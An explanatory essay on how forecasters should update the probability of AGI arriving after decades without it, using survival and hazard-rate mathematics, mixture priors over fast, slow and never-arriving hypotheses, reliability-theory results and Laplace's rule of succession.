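# Updating on years without AGI: fast-arrival, slow-arrival and never-arrives hypotheses

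## Arrival times, hazard rates and mixtures of hypotheses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to computer programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. AI researchers have pursued it since 1956 without success, and forecasters disagree about how much those years of failure should affect their forecasts. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956. Once a year, this person learns what inputs AI research has used, such as researcher-years and computation, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should now give to AGI arriving by some later year.

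The isolated forecaster never sees an AI system, so cannot judge how close the best current programs come to human ability or which steps remain. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion piece, lists the evidence such a person could still use. A well-funded scientific field explicitly aims to build AGI, and such fields have produced many impressive advances over the last few centuries, but developments as transformative as AGI are very rare. Forecasters call this reasoning the outside view because it starts from comparable cases and leaves aside the details of the project. Davidson wanted only a starting probability from it, which anyone with more detailed evidence could then adjust.

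How much a person should update on each year without AGI depends on what they believed at the outset. The first seventy years without AGI would not surprise someone who expected it to take a thousand, but someone who expected it within twenty has a good deal to reconsider. Most people who think about the question for the first time have no firm expectation of either kind. The mathematics below represents that uncertainty and shows how years without AGI should change it.

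### What counts as AGI, and when the clock starts

Davidson's definition covers either a single general program or a collection of narrower ones that can together do all the tasks. It also limits cost, so a program that matched a human worker at ten times the salary would not qualify. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy but sets no limit on cost, and "most" valuable work is a lower bar than Davidson's "virtually any" cognitive task. A system could plausibly meet one definition years before the other, so it is a mistake to count failures under one and then quote a probability under the other.

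Updating on non-arrival requires a fixed definition of AGI under which AGI has not yet arrived. Some people in 2026 say it has arrived. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", though according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) he specified no definition or test.

The usual starting date is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College workshop that most people take as the beginning of AI as a research field. Its organisers proposed to work from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, so general machine intelligence was among the field's aims from the start. Davidson's criterion for choosing the date is that failure before it should be very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. We learn very little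 from the absence of AGI in 1900, for example, because nobody was then running a research programme that could have produced it.

Other start dates are defensible, and the choice changes the forecast. For someone who thought beforehand that the first year of effort had a 1% chance of succeeding, Davidson's model with a 1956 start gives an 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020. A start in 1945, the date of the first digital computer, gives 8.4%. A start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 12%. A start in 1650, around the time philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a symbolic system, gives 3.3%, and a start in 5000 BC gives 0.22%.

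The last number shouldn't worry anyone much, because it treats a year of Neolithic farming as an attempt on AGI equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the seven millennia before 1956 become equivalent to about 139 modern years, and the probability rises back to 5.0%. The start date hardly matters for people who thought AGI very hard to begin with. A first-year chance of one in a thousand gives 1.5% whether they start counting in 1945, 1956 or 2000. The 1956 convention therefore seems safe enough for most purposes, though a late start raises the estimates of people who began as optimists.

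### Survival probability and hazard rate

Let $T$ be the time at which AGI arrives, in years from the start of the clock. The survival probability is the chance that it has still not arrived at time $t$:

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

The survival function $S$ gets its name from medicine and engineering, where it gives the probability that a patient is still alive or a machine part still works. Here it gives the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, so it starts at 1 and never rises.

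A forecaster at the start of the clock can read any probability off this curve. The chance that AGI arrives between two later dates $s$ and $t$ is $S(s) - S(t)$, the drop in the curve between them. A forecaster who has lived through to $s$ without AGI can rule out every arrival date before $s$, and must scale up what remains so that it adds to 1 again. Dividing by $S(s)$ does this:

$$P(\text{arrival by } t \mid \text{none by } s) = \frac{S(s) - S(t)}{S(s)}$$

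Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 10% chance to AGI by 2026 and a 28% chance to AGI by 2046. The survival probabilities are then 0.90 and 0.72. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance of arrival by 2046 becomes (0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90, which is 20%.

The probability of AGI by 2046 has fallen from 28% in the original forecast to 20%, because seventy of the ninety years have passed without it. But the probability of AGI between 2026 and 2046 has risen from 18% to 20%, because the 10% originally assigned to earlier years is now spread over the outcomes that are still possible. Saying that "the chance of AGI has gone down" is therefore ambiguous unless the period is specified.

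The hazard rate, or yearly chance, is the same calculation with a window of one year. It is the probability that AGI arrives in year $t$, given that it had not arrived before:

$$h(t) = \frac{S(t-1) - S(t)}{S(t-1)}$$

When time runs continuously the corresponding expression is $h(t) = -S'(t)/S(t)$, the rate at which the survival curve is falling as a fraction of its current height. At the low rates that matter here the two versions nearly coincide: a continuous rate of 0.05 a year gives a 4.9% chance over a full year. The hazard rates also determine the survival curve, since getting through $t$ years without AGI means getting through each of them in turn:

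$$S(t) = (1 - h(1)) \times (1 - h(2)) \times \dots \times (1 - h(t))$$

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. This differs from the chance, judged from the start, that AGI arrives in that year. If the hazard rate is always 1%, the probability at the outset that AGI arrives in exactly the fiftieth year is only 0.61%, because it may well have come sooner. A person who reaches the fiftieth year without AGI still faces a 1% chance in that year. The rest of the argument concerns the hazard rate.

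### Fast, slow and never

A prior is a probability assigned before taking some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. A probability can be both, relative to different evidence. Davidson points out that the "prior" in his title is technically also a posterior, because it already accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. One can then update it on other evidence, such as the state of current AI systems.

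A forecaster who knew that the hazard rate for AGI was exactly 1% a year would still put the chance for the next year at 1% after seventy years without it. Similarly, a fair six-sided die that has missed six ten times in a row still has a one in six chance of landing on six on the next throw. But if nobody has inspected the die, and it might have twenty sides or no six at all, ten misses are evidence about which kind of die it is. Nobody knows the hazard rate for AGI, so years without AGI are evidence about what that rate is.

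The simplest way to represent that ignorance is to list a few definite hypotheses about how hard AGI is, give each its own distribution of arrival times, and average them. The average is a mixture prior, the hypotheses are its components, and the probability a forecaster currently gives to a component is its weight. Three components are enough to show most of what happens:

- On the fast component AGI is easy, and the hazard rate is high.
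- On the slow component AGI is hard but achievable, and the hazard rate is low.
- On the never component AGI will not arrive at all, and the hazard rate is zero.

Write $w_F$, $w_S$ and $w_N$ for the starting weights, which add up to 1. The forecaster's overall survival probability is

$$S(t) = w_F\,S_F(t) + w_S\,S_S(t) + w_N$$

where $S_F$ and $S_S$ are the survival curves of the fast and slow components. The last term has no curve attached because on the never hypothesis survival is certain at every date.

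In an invented example, the yearly chance of arrival is 5% on the fast component and 0.5% on the slow one, and the starting weights are 30% fast, 50% slow and 20% never. The probability that AGI has still not arrived then changes over time as follows.

| Years since the start | Fast | Slow | Never | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| 70 | 3% | 70% | 100% | 56% |
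| 200 | under 0.01% | 37% | 100% | 38% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0% | 0.7% | 100% | 20% |

Holding the yearly chance constant within each component is a simplification, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957, when there had been almost no time to complete any of the steps, than in 1970. It keeps the arithmetic simple, and it means that any change in the forecaster's yearly chance comes from uncertainty about which component is true.

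The bottom row of the table shows the effect of including "never". Under the fast and slow components, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, so their survival curves fall to zero. The mixture's curve falls only to 20%, the weight on never. A forecaster with this view has no finite average arrival date, because some of the probability is not assigned to any date. If the weight on never is above one half, there is no median date either. Forecasts that allow for never therefore have to give either the probability of AGI by year X or a date conditional on AGI arriving at some point.

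"Never" is also wider than "impossible". It includes futures in which AGI could have been built but people gave up trying, or civilisation collapsed first. Davidson models only impossibility, and gives it an initial weight of 10% in his central and high-end estimates and 20% in his low-end one. He says he set these weights by intuition. It is hard to see what else he could have used, because a sufficiently slow component gives almost the same probabilities as never for a very long time. With a yearly chance of one in ten thousand, the probability of seeing no AGI in seventy years is 99.3%.

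### One event, many hypotheses

Mixtures also have a more familiar use, which can mislead here. If a factory ships a thousand lamps, three hundred of them flimsy and the rest sturdy, the weights in the mixture are proportions of real objects. As the flimsy lamps burn out, the mix of surviving lamps changes, and someone could count how many of each kind remain.

Unlike the lamps, AGI has only one history, and at most one of the components describes it correctly. If AGI is hard, it was just as hard in 1956, and the 30% on "fast" expressed only the forecaster's uncertainty. Davidson likewise presents his own figures as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. The algebra is the same as for the lamps, but for AGI the forecaster's opinion is what changes from year to year, so a falling yearly chance need not mean that research has slowed or that the problem has become harder. Nor can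 anyone check the starting weights by counting cases, so two careful people can start with quite different weights, and neither can prove the other wrong from the record of non-arrival alone.

The mathematics is older than its use on AI. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived his rule of succession, which estimates an unknown chance from a run of past successes and failures. His well-known example is the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has always risen so far. In the 1960s, engineers working on reliability theory, the study of how long equipment lasts, examined batches that mix weak and sturdy parts. Frank Proschan published the key theorem in 1963. From about 2012, people interested in AI forecasting began to borrow this reasoning, comparing each year without AGI to finding a drawer empty while searching a desk for a letter that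 may not be there. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) drew on Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate, though they forecast when researchers would see a clear path to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. Davidson credits them as forerunners. His own report differs from Laplace's rule mainly in its starting point, because that rule would have given the first year of AI research a 50% chance of success.

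## How non-arrival moves the weights and lowers the yearly chance

Suppose a forecaster starts in 1956 with a weight of 40% on a fast component, 40% on a slow one and 20% on never. AGI arrives at a rate of 10% a year under the fast component and 1% a year under the slow one. A year without AGI should then surprise nobody, since the chance of arrival that year was only about 10% even under the fast component. But the forecaster can still learn something from it, because the probability of such a year differed slightly across the three components.

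With a continuous rate $\lambda$, the probability of getting through one year without AGI is $e^{-\lambda}$, which is 90.5% for the fast component, 99.0% for the slow one and 100% for never. After a first year without AGI, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each component's weight by the probability of such a year under that component, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The multiplication turns 40%, 40% and 20% into 36.2%, 39.6% and 20%. These add up to 95.8%, the probability that the forecaster would have given beforehand to a first year without AGI. Dividing each result by 95.8% gives new weights of 37.8%, 41.3% and 20.9%.

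Each further year without AGI repeats the multiplication. After $t$ years the weight on component $i$, whose rate is $\lambda_i$, is

$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}}{S(t)}, \qquad S(t) = \sum_j w_j(0)\,e^{-\lambda_j t}$$

The denominator is the mixture's survival probability. Updating on seventy years at once gives the same weights as updating one year at a time. But the starting weights must not already reflect those years. Someone who settles on 40/40/20 in 2026 because it feels about right has presumably taken the long wait into account already, and should apply the formula only to the years after 2026.

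The calculation is simpler for two components at a time. Dividing one weight by the other cancels $S(t)$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{w_i(t)}{w_j(t)} = \frac{w_i(0)}{w_j(0)} \times e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)t}$$

The odds between two hypotheses depend only on the starting odds, the elapsed time and the gap between their yearly rates. The gap between fast and slow is nine percentage points, so each year without AGI multiplies the odds of fast against slow by 0.91, and they halve in under eight years. The gap between slow and never is one point, so each year multiplies the odds of never against slow by only 1.01. Those odds take 69 years to double and 230 years to rise tenfold. Seventy years of failed attempts are therefore strong evidence against the fast hypothesis but very weak evidence for never over slow.

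### Seventy years of updating

The table follows the same forecaster for seventy years. The last column gives the probability that AGI arrives within the following ten years.

| Years without AGI | Fast | Slow | Never | Yearly chance | Chance in next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 4.4% | 29% |
| 10 | 21% | 51% | 28% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 20 | 9% | 56% | 34% | 1.5% | 11% |
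| 30 | 4% | 57% | 39% | 0.96% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 54% | 45% | 0.61% | 5.6% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.51% | 4.8% |

The yearly chance falls by almost nine-tenths, although the rate within each component stays constant. Most of that fall comes in the first thirty years, as the forecaster shifts weight away from the fast component. The slow component gains weight for about three decades, then loses it, and by year 70 its weight has fallen to that of the never-arrives component. Both patterns follow from two short identities.

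To derive them, first write the hazard rate in terms of the weights. The hazard rate is $-S'(t)/S(t)$, and differentiating the sum above brings down a factor of $\lambda_j$ in each term, so

$$h(t) = \sum_i w_i(t)\,\lambda_i$$

The forecaster's yearly chance is thus the average of the components' rates, weighted by how much the forecaster currently believes each one. At the start this is 40% of 10 points plus 40% of 1 point, which is 4.4%. Differentiating the formula for $w_i(t)$ then gives the first identity:

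$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(h - \lambda_i)$$

A component gains weight while its own rate is below the forecaster's current yearly chance, and loses weight while its rate is above it. The larger the gap, the faster the weight changes in proportion to its size. At the start, the fast component loses 2.2 percentage points of weight a year, while the slow component gains 1.4 and the never-arrives component gains 0.9. The gains and the loss differ slightly because of rounding.

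The slow component has a rate of 1%, so it gains weight in each year without AGI as long as the yearly chance, averaged across the components, is above 1%. In this example the yearly chance falls to 1% after 28.9 years. After that, so little weight remains on the fast component that the average is below 1%, and each further year without AGI lowers the slow component's weight. The never component has a rate of zero, so its weight rises in every year without AGI.

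The second identity comes from differentiating $h$ and substituting the first:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,w_i\,(h - \lambda_i) = h^2 - \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i^2 = -\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the components' rates from $h$, using the current weights. It measures how much the hypotheses the forecaster still takes seriously disagree about the rate. The yearly chance falls at a speed equal to this variance, so forecasters revise faster when they are more unsure how hard AGI is, and don't revise at all once they have settled on a single rate. In the example, the yearly chance is falling by 0.21 percentage points a year at the start, 0.035 points a year after thirty years and 0.003 points a year after seventy.

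A variance cannot be negative, so with constant rates the yearly chance cannot rise while AGI fails to arrive. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) sets out the known result that, for two components with constant rates, the combined rate falls towards the lower of the two, which is its floor. If the forecaster had split belief equally between fast and slow and given nothing to never, the floor would be 1%, and the yearly chance after seventy years would be 1.02%. If never has any weight, the floor is zero.

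Even a small weight on the fast hypothesis can have a large effect on the yearly chance. After thirty years the fast component has less than 4% of the weight but still supplies about 40% of the yearly chance, because its rate is ten times that of the slow one. Two forecasters who both regard "AGI is easy" as a fringe view at that point, one giving it 4% and the other 1%, would differ noticeably in their forecasts for the following year.

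The slow component can gain weight for decades even though every year without AGI is evidence that AGI is harder than the forecaster thought. *Revisiting Relations between Stochastic Ageing and Dependence for Exchangeable Lifetimes* (2019) shows that, under conditions that constant rates satisfy, longer survival shifts the whole distribution of belief about the rate towards lower values. For any threshold, the probability that the true rate lies above it falls, or at least does not rise, as the wait goes on. In the example, the probability that the rate is above 5% falls from 40% to 0.1% over seventy years, and the probability that it is above zero falls from 80% to 50%. A middling rate such as 1% can gain weight from the first shift before it loses weight from the second.

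### A fall that the forecaster can see coming

The forecaster could have written down the whole table in 1956. If the yearly chance is going to fall anyway, why not adopt the lower one at once?

The table describes only the futures in which AGI does not arrive. At the outset there is a 4.2% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, which should raise the weight on the fast component from 40% to about 91%. In the other 95.8% of cases the weight falls to 37.8%. Averaging the two outcomes by their probabilities gives exactly 40%. The likely small fall and the unlikely large rise balance, so the forecaster has no reason to change the weight in advance. It also follows that someone who gave AGI a 4.4% yearly chance in 1956 and gives it 0.51% in 2026 may have held the same opinion throughout.

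Depending on the starting weights, someone who begins with a higher yearly chance can end up with a lower one. Suppose two people both put 20% on never, but an optimist puts 70% on fast and 10% on slow, while a pessimist puts 10% on fast and 70% on slow. The optimist starts with a yearly chance of 7.1% and the pessimist with 1.7%. Their figures cross shortly before year 40, and after seventy years the optimist is at 0.22% and the pessimist at 0.64%. By then both have almost ruled out fast arrival, so their figures depend mainly on how they divided the rest of their belief between slow and never. The optimist had put twice as much on never as on slow. Someone who was sure that AGI would be either easy or impossible should therefore be gloomier after a long wait than someone who always thought it would be hard.

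### Air conditioners in a jet fleet

Engineers found the same pattern in real machines. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000), Frank Proschan examined the times of successive failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet airplanes. When he pooled the data across the fleet, the failure rate appeared to fall with time, as if the systems improved with use. A system that had run for a long time seemed less likely to fail in the next hour than one that had just started its run.

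Proschan then looked at each airplane separately and found that the times between failures followed an exponential distribution, as they would with a constant failure rate, but that the rate differed between airplanes. The unreliable systems produced a large share of the short intervals. The systems still running after a long interval were mostly on the reliable airplanes, so the pooled failure rate at long intervals was close to the rate for those airplanes, without any individual system having to improve.

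He explained the pooled data with a theorem that covers much more than constant rates. If every distribution in a mixture has a hazard rate that never increases, the mixture's hazard rate never increases either. One can see why by letting the component rates $h_i(t)$ vary with time and repeating the derivation of the second identity:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{dh_i}{dt} - \mathrm{Var}(h_i)$$

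The first term is the average change in the components' own rates. If none of those rates is rising, this term is zero or negative. The variance term is always zero or negative, so the sum cannot be positive. If some component rates are rising, the first term can outweigh the second, and the theorem no longer determines whether the mixture's rate rises or falls.

A mixture that includes the never-arrives hypothesis needs slightly more care, because part of its probability belongs to no date. Langberg, León and colleagues handle this case in *The Extreme Points of the Set of Decreasing Failure Rate Distributions* by allowing some probability to lie at infinity. Their extended class of distributions is still closed under mixing, so a forecaster can add a never-arrives component to any set of components whose yearly chances don't rise, and the mixture's yearly chance still cannot rise.

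The theorem depends on only one of the components being true. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-disk failures, contrasts a mixture with competing risks. In a mixture, each drive belongs to one subpopulation, and only that subpopulation's failure rate applies to it. Under competing risks, every drive is exposed to several causes of failure at once and fails from whichever occurs first. If the causes are independent, their hazard rates add.

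A forecaster can confuse a list of promising routes to AGI with a list of hypotheses about how hard AGI is. Suppose two independent research programmes run side by side, one with a known 10% yearly rate of success and the other with a known 1% rate. The combined rate is 11% a year, and it stays at 11% however long both fail. The yearly chance falls only if the forecaster is unsure of the rates themselves, so forecasters should not put weights on routes as though they were hypotheses about difficulty.

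### From a fleet to a single event

Reliability theorists have given two explanations of why a mixture of constant rates has a falling rate, and the explanations differ in what the weights represent. In *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, Mi (1998) treats the weights as proportions of a population. Strong items make up a growing share of the survivors over time, so the failure rate of the surviving group falls. Mi calls this a "non-Bayes explanation" because it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. An observer could see the shares change by counting the survivors of each type.

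Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, showed that if an item has a constant but unknown failure rate, its predictive failure rate decreases for any prior over that rate, including a continuous one. The predictive rate is the one a person should forecast with after averaging over their uncertainty. Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, gave a simpler version in discrete time, which suits a forecaster who counts in whole calendar years. They also found that the predictive rate can only decrease.

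The two explanations use the same algebra, and an example from criminology shows how one leads to the other. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, note that the rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. Each person's risk could be fading, but the same decline would also appear if some former prisoners were reformed and others incorrigible, each with a constant risk. In their numerical illustration, 80% of a population has a rate of 6% per unit of time and the rest has a rate of 1%. The rate for the whole group starts at 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 75 units.

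A parole officer may be responsible for one person from that population without knowing which group the person belongs to. The officer's estimate of the risk should also start at 5% and fall to about 1.4% if nothing happens. It falls because the officer can be more confident that the person is low-risk, even though the person may not have changed.

The AGI forecaster is in much the same position as the officer, except that the officer can check in old records that about 80% of released prisoners belong to the high-risk group. Proschan could likewise measure each airplane's failure rate, because each one failed repeatedly. AGI has only one history, so the forecaster has to assume the 40/40/20 weights instead of measuring them across many cases.

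The jet-fleet analogy therefore gives much stronger support for the direction of the update than for the size of the fall. Barlow's result, which gives the direction, holds for any prior and doesn't require a population, but the size depends on starting weights that nobody can check.

Another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples shows a limit of the analogy. Over the last century it took more and more drilling to discover a given amount of oil, and they suggest that explorers probably found the biggest and most accessible fields first. This selection could outweigh any improvement in the geologists' skill. A company planning next year's wells faces a real change in the world, because the easy fields are gone. AI research might be similar if researchers solve the easier parts first, but that claim about the research would need its own evidence. The falling yearly chance in the table is not evidence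 for it, because the example assumes that the difficulty never changes.

### True and spurious duration dependence

Economists and statisticians who study waiting times call any change in the hazard rate with elapsed time duration dependence. It is true duration dependence if waiting changes the thing itself. Langberg and colleagues mention metals whose risk of failure falls because they harden as they are worked. It is spurious duration dependence if the rate falls only because the cases differ in ways the observer cannot see, as in Proschan's pooled data.

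In a mixture of constant rates, the whole fall in the yearly chance is spurious in this technical sense. A forecaster with those starting weights is still right to use the lower figure, though the word "spurious" might suggest otherwise.

Even with good data, it is hard to separate the effect of elapsed time from that of unobserved differences. Elbers and Ridder (1982) showed in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence* that researchers can separate them in the proportional hazard model, a standard model of waiting times, if the model also includes observed characteristics that affect the hazard rate. Lancaster and Nickell had argued that this was impossible. Heckman and Taber (1994), in *Econometric Mixture Models and More General Models for Unobservables in Duration Analysis*, likewise found that variation in such characteristics, across cases or over time, helps to separate the two effects.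 They also warned that a model can be identifiable in the conventional sense, meaning that ideal data would determine it, and still be impossible to estimate consistently.

Repeated waits can also help separate true from spurious duration dependence. In *Consistent Evidence on Duration Dependence of Price Changes*, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer used weekly store data to study how long shops leave a price unchanged. Their data included repeated spells, much as Proschan's included repeated failures from each airplane. Unobserved differences explained a large part of the fall in the observed hazard rate, but the underlying rate fell as well. True and spurious dependence can therefore occur together, even when one of them is large.

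None of these methods helps much with AGI, because there is only one wait for it, which has not ended and cannot repeat. Researchers can observe characteristics that ought to affect the hazard rate, such as the size of the field and the computing power it uses. But they can't test whether more of either leads to earlier arrival, as economists can for other inputs when they have thousands of waits to compare.

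The problem would remain even if the wait went on for centuries. Suppose a rival forecaster is certain about the difficulty and believes that the true hazard rate started at 4.4% in 1956 and has since fallen along exactly the path in the table, perhaps because the field is running out of ideas. The two forecasters then have the same survival curve and give the same probability to every arrival date, so no length of non-arrival can favour one over the other.

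The two forecasters would still disagree about what to do. Vaupel and Yashin warn that taking a population's pattern at face value can lead to bad policy when the outcome depends on how individuals respond, and something similar applies here. Suppose a funder in 2026 could set up a new research community, as capable as the one of 1956 but with none of its habits or assumptions. The rival forecaster, who thinks the old field has gone stale, might expect the newcomers to start again at a yearly chance of 4.4%. The forecaster with the mixture would give them 0.51%, because they would face the same problem, and seventy years of failure have made it unlikely that the problem is easy. To decide between these views, the funder would need evidence from inside the field, such as whether researchers still produce new ideas at the rate they once did.

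## Priors that spread difficulty over a continuous range

The forecaster who split belief 40/40/20 allowed for only two rates above zero, 10% a year and 1% a year. It would be strange to consider both of those rates possible but rule out 3%. Someone unsure how hard AGI is will usually want to spread belief over all the rates in between, and over rates far below 1%.

Bayes' rule works the same way on a continuous range of rates, with an integral in place of the sum, but the forecasts differ after a long wait. With a short list of rates, the forecaster eventually rules out all but the lowest, and the yearly chance of AGI settles at that rate. If the range extends continuously down to zero, some slower hypothesis always remains, so the yearly chance keeps falling, though more and more gradually.

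### Gamma-distributed rates

Statisticians often use a gamma distribution to spread belief over every positive rate. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates*, remark that applied work on mixtures had used practically nothing else, because the gamma keeps the computation simple. It gives the rate $\lambda$ the density

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$$

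The forecaster chooses two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average rate under this density is $\alpha/\beta$, which is the forecaster's initial yearly chance of AGI.

To find the survival probability, multiply the density at each rate by $e^{-\lambda t}$ and integrate:

$$S(t) = \frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\int_0^\infty \lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-(\beta+t)\lambda}\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

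The integral is easy because it has the same form as the one that makes the original density add up to 1, with $\beta+t$ in place of $\beta$. The hazard rate follows from $-S'(t)/S(t)$:

$$h(t) = \frac{\alpha}{\beta+t}$$

This distribution of arrival times is a Lomax distribution, the version of the Pareto distribution that starts at time zero.

After $t$ years without AGI, the forecaster's belief about the rate is still a gamma distribution with the same $\alpha$, but with $\beta+t$ in place of $\beta$. One can therefore think of the forecaster's initial scepticism as equivalent to $\beta$ earlier years without AGI. The variance of the updated distribution is $\alpha/(\beta+t)^2$, which is also the speed at which $h(t)$ falls, as the identity for mixtures of constant rates requires.

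With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 100$, the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1%, falls to 0.59% after seventy years and reaches 0.5% after a hundred. It takes another two hundred years to halve again. The median wait is 100 years, but the average wait is infinite, as it is whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or less, even though the forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive eventually.

### The hypotheses near zero

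The gamma distribution is used for convenience, and nobody has a strong reason to believe in its exact shape. After a long enough wait, most of that shape stops affecting the forecast. A year without AGI multiplies the density at rate $\lambda$ by $e^{-\lambda}$, so after $t$ years the rates much above $1/t$ have almost no weight left. After a thousand years, the density at a rate of 0.5% has fallen to less than 1% of its original value. The forecast then depends almost entirely on how the forecaster originally spread belief over rates very close to zero.

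Finkelstein and Esaulova make this precise. Suppose the component rates are constant and their density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}$ near zero and, apart from that factor, bounded everywhere. Then the hazard rate of the mixture approaches $\alpha/t$, regardless of the density's shape away from zero. If the density at zero is finite and positive, then $\alpha$ is 1 and the yearly chance of arrival in later years is about $1/t$.

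Suppose one forecaster in 1956 thinks every rate of AGI arrival from 0 to 10% a year is equally likely, and another thinks the same of every rate from 0 to 50%. They start with yearly chances of 5% and 25%. After seventy years without AGI, their estimates are 1.42% and 1.43%, so their initial disagreement about how easy AGI might be barely affects their forecasts.

A third forecaster, who spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1%, starts at 0.5% and is at 0.44% after seventy years, still far from $1/70$ (about 1.4%). Seventy years is too short to rule out much of that range. The limit describes the forecasts of initial optimists much better than those of initial sceptics, for whom it would apply only after several centuries.

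If the range starts above zero, the mixture's hazard rate instead tends to the lowest rate in the range, as Finkelstein and Esaulova show. A forecaster who was sure the rate was at least 0.1% a year would never go below 0.1%. This greatly changes forecasts for the year 12000 but hardly affects those for the next decade. After seventy years without AGI, someone who spread belief evenly from 0.1% to 10% would estimate 1.52% a year, compared with 1.42% for someone whose range went down to zero.

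The dependence on rates near zero is awkward because forecasters have very little evidence about such rates. They might find evidence on whether ambitious research projects tend to take thirty years or three hundred. But they would find it much harder to judge whether a yearly chance of one in ten thousand is more plausible than one in a hundred thousand, since no research field is old enough to show the difference.

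### Laplace's rule applied to AGI

Laplace's rule of succession also spreads belief over a continuous range, but it applies to separate trials. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance $p$ of success and treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After $n$ failures and no successes, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is $1/(n+2)$.

Davidson applies the rule with one trial per calendar year. Between 1956 and 2020 the field had 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. To find the chance by 2036, he multiplies the chances of failure in each of the sixteen years in turn, with the estimate falling slightly after every failure:

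$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\dots\times\frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson does not accept this figure, because the same rule would have given estimates that were too high when research began. Before any failures the estimate is 1/2, so someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume as little as possible, also gives 50% for the first year and 82% for the first ten.

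People in 1956 already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule leaves this knowledge out, so under the rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. The rule would give the same forecast for any goal that people had failed to reach for 64 years, including Davidson's example of building a ladder to the moon. Its 20% forecast for 2036 is too high, because a sensible starting estimate would be lower and would lower that forecast too.

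He has a similar complaint about the common rule of thumb that if something has lasted $X$ years, one should expect it to last about another $X$. Someone who applied this rule to a month-old building would expect it to stand for only about another month. The rule doesn't account for our knowledge that buildings usually stand for decades. It becomes reasonable only when something has already lasted much longer than anyone expected.

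The early forecasts from Laplace's rule also depend on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years, and with monthly trials it gives 99%. Nothing about AI research makes a year the natural unit, which is a good reason to distrust these early forecasts. The choice of unit matters much less after a long wait. Counting in months, the forecaster in 2020 has seen 768 failures and faces 192 more trials by 2036, and the chance of AGI by then is still 20%.

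### A rule that does not depend on the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace the rule's dependence on trial length to the prior. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The seismologists disagree because, before seeing any data, the first had implicitly given a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second a chance of 1/11.

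To fix this, they choose a prior over the yearly rate that stays the same when someone switches from years to months. The only such density is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Its total is infinite, so it isn't a proper probability distribution, but updating it with Bayes' rule gives a proper one if the event has happened at least once. After $S$ events in $T$ years, the updated distribution over the rate is a gamma distribution with $\alpha = S$ and $\beta = T$.

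AGI has never happened, so $S$ is zero and the updated density still has an infinite total. Putting zero into the formula anyway gives the absurd answer that AGI will certainly never arrive. Sevilla and Erdil get around this in two ways. They take Laplace's rule and let the trials become infinitely short, and they also use a weak version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. Both routes give the same probability of a further $t$ years without the event after $T$ years without it:

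$$P(\text{none in the next } t \mid \text{none in } T) = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-1}$$

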